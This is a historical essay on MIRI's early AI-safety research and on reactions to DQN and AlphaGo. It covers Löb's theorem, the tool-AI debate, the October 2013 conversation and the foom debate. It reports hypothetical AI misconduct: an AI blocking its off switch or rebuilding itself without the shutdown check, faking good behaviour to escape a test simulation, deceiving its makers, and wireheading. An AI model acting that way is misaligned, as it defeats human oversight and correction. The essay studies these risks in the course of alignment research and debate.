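Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues set out the plan in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010). They accepted that nobody could guarantee what would happen once an AI acted in the world, but thought people might guarantee what it was trying to do. They thought strong guarantees were possible because code runs on chips that are almost perfectly predictable. An AI can recover from a failed tactic by trying another, but it might have to make a million changes to its own code without a single catastrophic one.

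The researchers suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people, asking questions or scanning brains, rather than proposing to write those values by hand. They wanted to design the mechanisms that would keep the AI's goals stable, and this led them to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle, shows how a decision rule can be unstable. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take just the closed one. An AI that considers only what its choice will cause takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what is in them, and gets $1,000. But if it could rewrite itself before the prediction, it would turn itself into an AI that takes only the closed box, and get $1 million. Even a careful check of the original rule would then no longer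 apply, because the AI would be using a different one.

Another gap is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its knowledge, so it gives the correct digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place of pi a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. An AI with no time to calculate the digit should presumably give each of the ten a probability of 10%. It would often be similarly uncertain about what rewrites of its own code would do, because it couldn't run every possible one to find out.

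### Löb's theorem and the untrustworthy copy

The programme's best-known result concerns self-reference. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an AI, the parent, takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It works in a formal proof system T, which consists of some axioms and rules for deriving other statements from them. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The parent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will be cleverer and will think of actions that the parent can't. So it tries a general argument:

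1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. If T contains a proof that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. It must prove the second step in T as well, but Löb's theorem makes that impossible, even though the parent relies on T for everything it does.

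Write □S for "T contains a proof of S". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that for any statement S,

if T proves (□S → S), then T proves S.

A proof system can prove "if this statement is provable here, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. Suppose S is the statement "action b is safe", where b would in fact wreck the AI's goal. If the parent could prove the second step for every action, it could prove that step for b, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that b is safe. An AI that could trust its copy in this way could prove that any disastrous action was safe.

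The theorem follows from a more famous one, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □S → S.
2. Add "S is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that T contains no proof of S, because if T did, S would be true.
3. If T contains no proof of S, then adding "S is false" can't produce a contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
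4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
5. T therefore contradicts "S is false", which means that T proves S.

The parent can avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be a system T₀ with an added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and build T₂, T₃ and so on in the same way. An AI that uses T₁ can then trust one that uses T₀. But an AI that starts with T₁₀₀ and drops one level with each rewrite reaches T₀ after 100 rewrites, and can't approve another successor this way. An AI that is meant to improve itself also shouldn't have to trust less mathematics after each rewrite.

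Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but only for agents that reason by logic. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve its successors. When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that its content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and that the logic it used was poorly suited to almost any environment outside a computer chip.

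### Proof and training

The obstacle from Löb's theorem looks central if an AI rewrites itself only when it has a proof, because even the first rewrite is blocked. It looks much less relevant if people train the AI. Backpropagation changes millions of weights at every step, and neither the training program nor the people running it prove anything about the new weights. They test the result instead, so the theorem doesn't stop them, but they also have no guarantee that the network's goal has stayed the same.

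Agents that reason probabilistically seem to avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing this out in 2013. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind.

But Yudkowsky wanted proof because small chances of corrupting an AI's goal add up over many rewrites, and giving up proof brings back that risk. In early 2013 he wrote of an AI making a billion changes to itself. A trained network, however, can become dangerous without ever rewriting its own code.

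### Theory first, or distrust of networks?

According to MIRI's transcript of an October 2013 meeting with visitors, Yudkowsky valued the Löb problem because it was well defined enough for other people to work on, as very few problems in Friendly AI were. He didn't claim that solving it would make AI safe. He told the visitors that it was "not a big obstacle to AI" and might never arise in the theory behind a real AI.

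He defended starting with such unrealistic problems by comparing them to chess. A program that plays perfectly by searching every possible game would need an impractical amount of computing power, but he argued that someone who can't describe that program doesn't understand chess well enough to write a practical one. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) added a historical example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon answered that in 1950 by describing the game as a branching tree of moves. MIRI wanted a comparable description of general intelligence.

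Chess has exact rules, however, and nobody knew whether intelligence could be described as exactly. One critic of the tiling paper thought there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The critic saw no more reason to choose Yudkowsky's model than to model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky replied that a paper about an economy building another economy with the same basic prices would interest him too. He said that every line of research has to start somewhere, and that a formal model at least lets people say exactly what is wrong with it.

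Soares and Fallenstein gave four reasons for their choice of problems, none of which involved neural networks. They wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, whose solutions would help with safety in particular, and that people couldn't safely leave to an AI. They excluded program verification, although they considered it crucial, because plenty of people already worked on it.

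Soares and Fallenstein came closest to the old complaint when they described an experiment with an evolutionary algorithm. Bird and Layzell had used the algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. It found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing isn't enough, and that people also need to understand why a system should work outside the tests.

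Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, objected to neural networks much more directly. In a 2013 article on transparency, he wrote that safety engineers distrusted neural networks, even very accurate ones, because nobody could show that they would behave well on every possible input. Logic-based systems were usually easier to inspect, and engineers could sometimes prove things about them, as they had for parts of flight-control and railway software. Muehlhauser suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in making opaque ones more transparent.

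He thought a logic program with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he didn't know whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. He also thought better tools for inspecting a system might matter more than the type of system. He mentioned that Andrew Ng had visualised what a small network had learned by finding the input that most strongly activates each unit. Interpretability researchers later used this technique a great deal.

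Muehlhauser also gave more ordinary reasons for the move to mathematics. He told the October visitors that he had switched from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013, partly because nobody else was doing the technical work and partly because it attracted more talented people and more academic interest.

So MIRI justified the individual problems in its documents mainly by its wish to have a theory first. Distrust of learned systems seems to have had more influence on what kind of AI the theory should describe. Muehlhauser told the same visitors that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He expected learning to work, but MIRI studied a different kind of machine because its staff doubted that anybody could make the kluge safe afterwards.

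### Why brain-like AI came last

The 2010 paper did recommend one route to safe AI that needed no theory of stable goals, by emulating the brains of particular people whose motivations were known. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* listed imitating the brain with neural networks and evolutionary algorithms as one of three paths to AGI. But it warned that a superintelligence would have no reason to have humanlike motives, and it made an exception only for whole brain emulation.

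These two claims leave neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying a person, in a bad position. Bostrom drew the conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide audience, where he suggested that neuromorphic AI might be the least safe of the three. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

| Route | Would its makers understand how it thinks? | Where would its motives come from? |
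|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Not necessarily | A particular person |
| Designed AI | Yes, if the design succeeds | A goal that its makers specified |
| Neuromorphic AI | Only partly | Borrowed mechanisms and training |

A brain emulation could be as opaque as a neural network. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2013 that an emulation built at that time would be mostly a black box. People would trust it only because they knew the person it copied. A neuromorphic AI would also be hard to interpret, and its motives would be unfamiliar.

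Bostrom worried about this partly because the safest route might lead to the most dangerous one. To emulate a brain, researchers would have to learn a lot about how its parts work, and somebody could use that knowledge to build a neuromorphic AI before any emulation was ready. With some invented figures, suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving if emulation comes first, 50% with designed AI and 30% with neuromorphic AI. If a big push for emulation has only a 20% chance of getting there before neuromorphic AI, the overall chance is

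0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%,

which is worse than the 50% for designed AI. Even if emulation did come first, people would still have to survive the later arrival of AI.

The ranking depended almost entirely on argument, since none of the three existed. A machine that copied the brain's emotions and social instincts might turn out kinder than a designed AI with a slightly wrong goal. The comparison also unfairly favours designed AI, because that category includes only designs that succeed.

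### The "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who was building an AGI himself and was on good terms with the institute, thought its position was far too pessimistic. The text that IEET, a technology think tank, republished sums up what he called the "Scary Idea": anybody who succeeded in building advanced AGI was highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for it. So he constructed one:

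1. An advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design will probably improve itself very quickly.
2. The result will probably be one of the vast majority of possible minds that don't fit human values.
3. Those values are complex and fragile, so such a mind probably won't keep people around.

Goertzel thought this made sense for anybody who accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them. Even somebody who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all three together only about a 51% chance (0.8³). The second step is also doubtful as stated, because developers don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds. Yudkowsky's better argument for this step was that training on examples can produce a goal that looks right until the AI becomes powerful. That argument doesn't depend on how many kinds of mind are possible, though it doesn't show how likely the failure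 is.

In early 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala raised a more practical problem in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. They expected that a team using messy, imperfect methods would build AGI well before anyone finished a provably safe design. They would rather have a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety than a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety. Multiplying chance by safety gives 16% for the first option and 10% for the second.

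Yudkowsky replied that the 40% was an illusion. He had seen many ideas whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working, and he was sure they had no chance, because the risks would add up over a billion changes. If he was right, the comparison was 0% against 10%. But he was relying on his own assessment of ideas that nobody could test, and he didn't say what would help if the messy team won. Fox and Sotala wanted at least some work on that case.

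### Tools instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, the "tool AI". It would be like Google Maps, which displays a route that the driver can choose whether to follow. A tool AI would produce and explain plans for harder questions, but wouldn't carry them out. Karnofsky thought Friendly AI would still be hard, but that people had practically no chance of solving the problem without such tools, so they should wait until they had them.

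Yudkowsky answered that a plan can be dangerous even if people carry it out themselves. In his example, people ask an AI for a way to cure malaria, and it designs a laboratory that would do it. The design includes the code for a small, uncontrolled AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The full explanation is too long for anybody to follow, but people build the laboratory anyway. Karnofsky agreed this was a good argument. He still thought people might be able to read the plans, and that relying on this was more likely to work than trying to work out Friendliness from pure theory.

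Soares and Fallenstein's fourth criterion is a partial reply to him. They were happy to leave computer vision to future AI systems, but not the problem of stopping an AI from deceiving its makers, because an AI with a reason to deceive them couldn't be trusted to solve it. This doesn't settle whether people could have AI systems that were useful for safety research but had no reason to deceive them.

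### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky brought Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, both from Stanford, to meet Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements and a 62-page transcript of the meeting.

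Amodei asked why an AI had to be safe from the ground up. He imagined that within 10 or 20 years Google would sell a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, and that nobody would understand exactly how it worked. He asked whether it would be unsafe to put this system into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky first asked whether it was neuromorphic. He said that most of the cortex might be doing more or less the same thing, so a system that saw as people do could probably learn to do many other things.

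If it only did vision, though, he was "basically happy" to include it. He didn't object to existing statistical learning at its current level of power, but he would have been "much more worried" about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon. He became nervous when a learned system chose actions, and much more nervous when it controlled changes to the AI itself. This position was considerably milder than his 2008 statement that neural networks were unsuitable for Friendly AI.

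Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees as stated. For example, if 1,000 draws from a barrel all succeed, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one fails is 1/1,002. But this estimate applies only if the next draw comes from the same barrel, and he thought a superintelligence would be in a situation that no test had covered.

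Yudkowsky gave his smiley-face example again, and both visitors found it implausible. Steinhardt called the AI "extraordinarily dysfunctional". He argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky replied that this was true of beliefs but not of values. An AI that believes things fall upwards will soon find out it is wrong, but if 10% of its goal changes, nothing it observes will show that the new goal is a mistake.

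Steinhardt then made a point that Hibbard had only approached in 2006. He said that to predict people, an AI would have to form a concept of what they really want, as distinct from what somebody could trick them into accepting. That concept might be one among a thousand and have no connection to the AI's actions, but people could try to connect the AI's goals to it instead of defining human values from scratch. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would form the right concept. He thought it had good reason to learn what makes people say yes, including every way of fooling them, but no reason to separate out what they would want on reflection.

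They came closest to agreeing on what their disagreement depended on. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate. Yudkowsky was pessimistic because AI researchers look for methods that work, try to understand them afterwards, and use them anyway if they can't. Deep learning developed much this way over the following decade.

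Yudkowsky knew much less about neural networks. He recalled an old enthusiasm for networks that nobody understood, and said, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered, "What? No, neural networks are the hottest thing around." They spoke a year after Krizhevsky and his colleagues won the image-recognition contest. Yudkowsky said the newer deep belief networks were different because researchers now looked inside them to see which categories they were forming. Some researchers did this, but networks were about to become much larger and harder to interpret.

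Steinhardt wanted MIRI to work on how an AI could learn what people value, which excited him far more than the Löb problem. He mentioned programs that watched a person drive and inferred how much the driver cared about smooth or slippery roads. Yudkowsky replied that people had already sorted the roads into types for the program. He asked who was working on the general problem, and Steinhardt didn't know of anybody. Yudkowsky expected that nobody would be working on it in 30 years either.

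Steinhardt and Yudkowsky ended by discussing a problem that applies to trained systems as much as to designed ones. Suppose an AI wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks. If somebody switches the AI off, the stack will be shorter, so the AI has a reason to block the off switch. Steinhardt first suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky replied that the check was a feature of the computer, and that the AI could build itself another computer without it. He wanted an AI that could reason about its own shutdown and still not resist. Steinhardt agreed that this was hard, but thought researchers should solve simpler problems first.

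The following January, Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser to present AI safety to other researchers as avoiding unacceptable software errors, since people increasingly relied on autonomous systems. According to notes published by MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted an article along those lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited about the framing.

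## Reactions to deep reinforcement learning, 2013 to 2017

In October 2013 Yudkowsky thought that neural networks had lost. About two months later, DeepMind described a network that had learned to play video games from the images on the screen. By 2017 its networks had beaten the best human Go players and then learned the game again without any human examples. These systems combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, much as Legg had hoped in 2009. Yudkowsky was surprised by how fast they improved, but he thought they supported a position he had taken in 2008.

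### Learning Atari games from the screen

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) called their system a deep Q-network, or DQN. It takes in the last four frames of the game, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. It shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so the four frames make an input of 28,224 numbers.

The network has one output for each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allows. Each output is a prediction, called Q, of the total points the player will earn by taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later points counting for less. The system usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes picks one at random so that it keeps trying new things.

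The training rule is a close relative of the temporal-difference rule that Legg thought the brain used. After each action, the system compares its prediction with a target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q on the next screen).

Here r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Suppose the network predicts 2 for moving left. The system moves left and earns 1 point, and the highest Q on the next screen is 3. If γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so backpropagation adjusts the weights to move the prediction from 2 towards 3.7.

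Researchers had reasons to doubt that this would work. A backgammon program had reached a superhuman level with a similar method 20 years earlier, but attempts to repeat the success in chess and Go had gone badly, and many people decided that backgammon was a special case. Others had shown that the network's predictions could grow without limit. One reason is that the network is trained toward targets computed from its own predictions, so the targets move whenever its weights change. Another is that the program's moves determine which examples it learns from. If moving left looks best, nearly all the new examples come from the left side of the screen.

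DQN's remedy was "experience replay". The system stored the last million frames and trained on small random samples from them, which mixed old situations with new ones. Mnih and colleagues had no proof that this would keep training stable, but it did in all their experiments.

They trained the same design separately on seven games, changing almost nothing between them:

| Game | Random play | Better of two earlier learning methods | DQN | Human expert |
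|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat a human expert, who had played each game for about two hours, on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It was far behind on the three games at the bottom of the table, which reward longer plans. The team also compared DQN with neural networks that other researchers had evolved, and DQN's best score from a single playthrough was higher on every game except Space Invaders.

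In February 2015 the team, which included Legg and Hassabis, published a larger test in *Nature*. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, added a second copy of the network to calculate the targets. They updated this copy only from time to time, so the targets stayed still for a while. The new version beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games. On 29 of them it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, calculated as

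100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random).

By the same formula, the 2013 system scored 560% on Breakout and 6% on Seaquest, so "human-level" describes very uneven abilities. In Breakout, the newer system learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball knocked out bricks from behind. It did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, another game that needs long plans.

In *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), Kumaran and Hassabis compared DQN's experience replay to the way the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences during rest, and reported that DQN's performance collapsed without replay. Replay is the best support DQN offers for Hassabis's plan to borrow algorithms from the brain, though a robotics researcher had already combined it with a neural network by 1993.

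### Russell and Bostrom on the Atari result

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and drafted a widely signed open letter in January 2015 calling for research on keeping AI beneficial. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said of DQN, "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed."

Russell also thought DQN lacked high-level actions. A person who needs to get through a locked door treats "unlock the door" as one step and works out the details later. DQN had to plan in tiny joystick movements, so it failed when a reward was many movements away. Russell thought there were two or three problems of this kind, and he saw no clear obstacle to human-level AI if researchers solved them all. He gave no date, but he was treating a neural network as a plausible part of the route.

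He said it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of raising the score. He was more worried that a future system with a robot arm might open the console and change the number on the screen, which researchers call "wire-heading".

Training rewrites DQN's weights millions of times, while the few lines of code that define the reward stay the same. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about keeping a goal through a thousand rewrites. But a proof about those lines wouldn't show how the trained network would behave in a situation it had never seen. The reward also differed from the game's score. To make training easier, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so a large bonus gave the same reward as a small one.

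In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom said that AI researchers had moved from entering knowledge by hand to building algorithms that learn from raw data. He gave the Atari player as an example, since one system could now learn many different games. He added that AI was still nowhere near people's ability to learn and plan across different areas.

### One learning algorithm for the whole brain

Jacob Cannell attacked the older view more directly in a 2015 essay on LessWrong. He argued that the site's founding essays relied on a theory called "evolved modularity", in which evolution gave the brain many complicated circuits, each specialised for one mental task. He thought the cortex was instead a "universal learning machine" that acquires nearly all its abilities from experience. As evidence, he cited the rewired ferrets that Bostrom had discussed in 1998, and blind people who learn to navigate by echoes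 using brain areas that normally handle vision.

If the brain is a collection of special circuits, building AGI may require designing a counterpart for each, but if it is one learner, a good enough learning algorithm in a big enough network might produce AGI. Cannell noted that a single graphics card could already train a network with about 10 billion connections, and thought a brain-sized network might soon be within reach of a large organisation. One reader calculated that the brain's 150 trillion connections would need 15,000 such cards, and asked how much more computing power the necessary trial and error would take.

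Another reader objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everybody, and that damage to one of them can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces. The reader argued that a general learner ought to give the job to another region. Cannell answered that a region's job may depend on its location. The visual cortex, for instance, may handle vision because it gets the signals from the eyes first. He also said that people often recover from brain damage by relearning what they lost. His first answer explains well why regions do the same jobs in nearly everybody, but his second doesn't explain why some losses are permanent.

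Cannell thought this approach could be safe, too. He suggested raising AIs in simulated worlds that had no computers, and moving only the well-behaved designs into more advanced worlds and eventually the real one. The test would work only if the AI didn't realise it was in a simulation, since otherwise it might behave well just to get out. A reader asked how anybody could tell from the logs whether a neural network had realised this. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about opacity in 2008, and it applied to Cannell's plan because the plan depended on neural networks.

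### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves. That makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, explain how DeepMind's AlphaGo looked at a tiny fraction of these and still played well:

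1. A "policy network" learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions in online games. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.
2. A copy of this network played against its own earlier versions, and training made the moves from games it won more likely. It ended up beating the original in more than 80% of games.
3. A "value network" learned to predict the winner from a position. When the team trained it on whole human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. They fixed this by using 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself.
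4. A tree search used the policy network to decide which moves to examine and the value network to judge where they led.

The search runs many simulations from the current position. At each step, it follows the move with the highest

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose move A has P = 0.6 and an average result of 0.50 after nine tries, while move B has P = 0.2 and an average of 0.48 after one try. If u is exactly P / (1 + N), A gets 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 and B gets 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58, so the search tries B next. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of one fast game played from there to the end. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move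 it tried most often.

AlphaGo was therefore a hybrid of tree search and neural networks. Its search descended from the tree of moves that Shannon described in 1950, which MIRI had held up as a model of theory coming before practice. The networks made the tree small enough to use by supplying judgement that nobody had written down.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo*). In his 2014 book, Bostrom had written that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent pace. AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years after the book was published.

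### Yudkowsky during the match

Yudkowsky wrote a long Facebook post after AlphaGo's second win over Lee and published it during the third game. Human experts had kept judging the positions to be even, or better for Lee, until AlphaGo won. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested that they had mistakenly expected a strong player to build a visible lead. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by half a point over a 95% chance of winning by 20.

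He thought this was a small example of how hard it would be to recognise a superhuman AI's plans, and how people might not notice they were losing to one until the end. He added that AlphaGo probably wasn't hiding its strength, because it had no model of human beings. It also had exactly the goal its makers intended. The match is therefore good evidence that people can fail to understand a trained system's methods, but it is little evidence of whether training gives a system the wrong goal.

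Then AlphaGo played some strange moves in the fourth game and lost. Yudkowsky had compared trying to spot its mistakes to looking for exploitable patterns in share prices with the naked eye. He added a note to his post saying the loss had at least partly invalidated it. He now called AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs", and thought machines might spend longer than he had expected being partly superhuman, with flaws that people can still find and exploit.

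In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan from around the same time, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he didn't expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms discovered through neuroscience, "any more than the first airplanes looked like birds." This resembles his 2008 posts against neural networks but is a narrower claim. A system like AlphaGo fits it quite well, since its designers didn't get backpropagation or tree search by studying brains. He also said that nobody had a graph of progress towards an AI capable of strong self-improvement, so nobody could know whether it was near or far.

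### Go without human games

The next version learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which had one network instead of two. This network gives a probability for each move and also predicts the winner. It starts with random weights, and then repeats a cycle:

1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. This takes about 0.4 seconds.
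2. The search usually finds better moves than the network first suggested. Training therefore makes the network's probabilities more like the search's choices. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 60% of its tries on it, training pushes the 10% towards 60%.
3. Training also moves the network's prediction of the winner closer to what happened.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games, which makes the search stronger too.

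Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero was learning from the strongest player in the world, itself. It played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It used 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the older version used 48.

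A larger network then trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of the time:

| Program | Learned from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | No | 5,185 |
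| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

The last row shows how much the search still contributed. Without it, the program dropped by more than 2,000 points.

### One powerful design or a great deal of knowledge

Within days, Yudkowsky used the result to reopen an argument with Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated on Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013.

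Yudkowsky thought a small team could get far ahead of everyone else with the right architecture, meaning the basic design of the mind, especially if the AI then improved itself. He pointed out that people have a better architecture than chimpanzees and can do vastly more. Hanson thought architecture mattered much less than accumulated content, the huge stock of knowledge and specialised parts that a capable system needs. He expected many companies to build and trade these parts, so no single company would get far ahead. He saw humanity's lead over chimpanzees as a one-time gain from culture, which lets people pass on what they learn.

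DeepMind's systems seemed to test Yudkowsky's and Hanson's positions, although their debate wasn't about neural networks and either man could have been right whatever method produced AGI. In his 2016 post, Yudkowsky wrote that one company with a big insight had jumped ahead of everyone else, without buying any parts from the companies that already sold Go programs. Hanson answered that this is normal for a single product. He argued that one firm's washing machine can suddenly become much better, but a nation's economy grows steadily because it adds up many such improvements. He thought AGI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a product's. He asked Yudkowsky's side to collect data showing that AI software advanced in bigger jumps than other software.

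Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, made three main points:

- AlphaGo Zero had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Hanson had expected the need for such knowledge to slow AI down.
- The program was simple, and DeepMind hadn't needed a market of suppliers to build it.
- Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI rewriting its own code.

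Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool, but that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He had never claimed that researchers had found them all. He thought AGI would need complicated combinations of many tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture, and that one more tool was hardly evidence either way. He thought progress, averaged over all the things people do, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

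DeepMind's own experiments support part of Yudkowsky's first point. The team trained an identical network to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero, after less than a day of training, could beat it. The network's design also clearly mattered a lot. When the team compared designs trained on the same games, a newer type of layered network added about 600 rating points, and merging the two networks into one added roughly 600 more.

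But most of the improvement came without discarding human knowledge. AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and some hand-designed features, was already 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee. AlphaGo Zero added only 327 more, some of which may have come from a larger network or longer training.

AlphaGo Zero also had plenty of accumulated content. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for better ones. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", a type of capture that beginners learn early. Its weights held all this knowledge after three days because it could generate its own experience so quickly.

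Go is unusually well suited to learning from simulation. A simulated game is exactly as informative as a real one, the rules never change, and the winner is always clear. Nobody can run 19 accurate simulations a second of a company or a war, and a real mistake in either may take years to show up. Go can therefore show that a simple architecture is enough when experience is easy to generate, but it can't settle the debate, because Hanson's argument was about a world where experience is usually harder to get.

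Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He pointed out that people had the same perfect rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. If Hanson's side now meant to assume that the real world is hard to learn, he wanted them to state that assumption explicitly and watch for evidence against it. The request was fair, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

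The result was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's only to the extent that it was more likely if Yudkowsky was right. If it was twice as likely, someone who had given his view a 50% chance should have raised that to 67%. Hanson in effect claimed that it was equally likely on both views, in which case nobody should have changed their mind. Several readers took a position in between and called the result weak evidence for Yudkowsky.

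Cannell wrote in 2015 that recent evidence supported Hanson, which surprised a reader who thought Hanson's view was closer to the modular theory that Cannell rejected. The confusion arose partly because a universal learner fits both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. It has one simple architecture, as Yudkowsky expected, and nearly all its abilities come from learned content, as Hanson expected.

### A faster pace or a different method

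Yudkowsky wrote in the 2017 post that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He was admitting a mistake about timing, but he didn't say that training neural networks was now the most likely way to reach AGI, and he stressed that people have some general ability that AlphaGo lacked. Someone can expect AGI years sooner because the field is moving fast and still expect it to come from a different method. Of the writers who reacted in these years, Cannell argued most directly that AGI would come from a large learning network.

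Neither the admission nor the argument answered the safety objection. In 2017, nobody could read AlphaGo Zero's goals from its weights, the same problem Yudkowsky had described in 2008.

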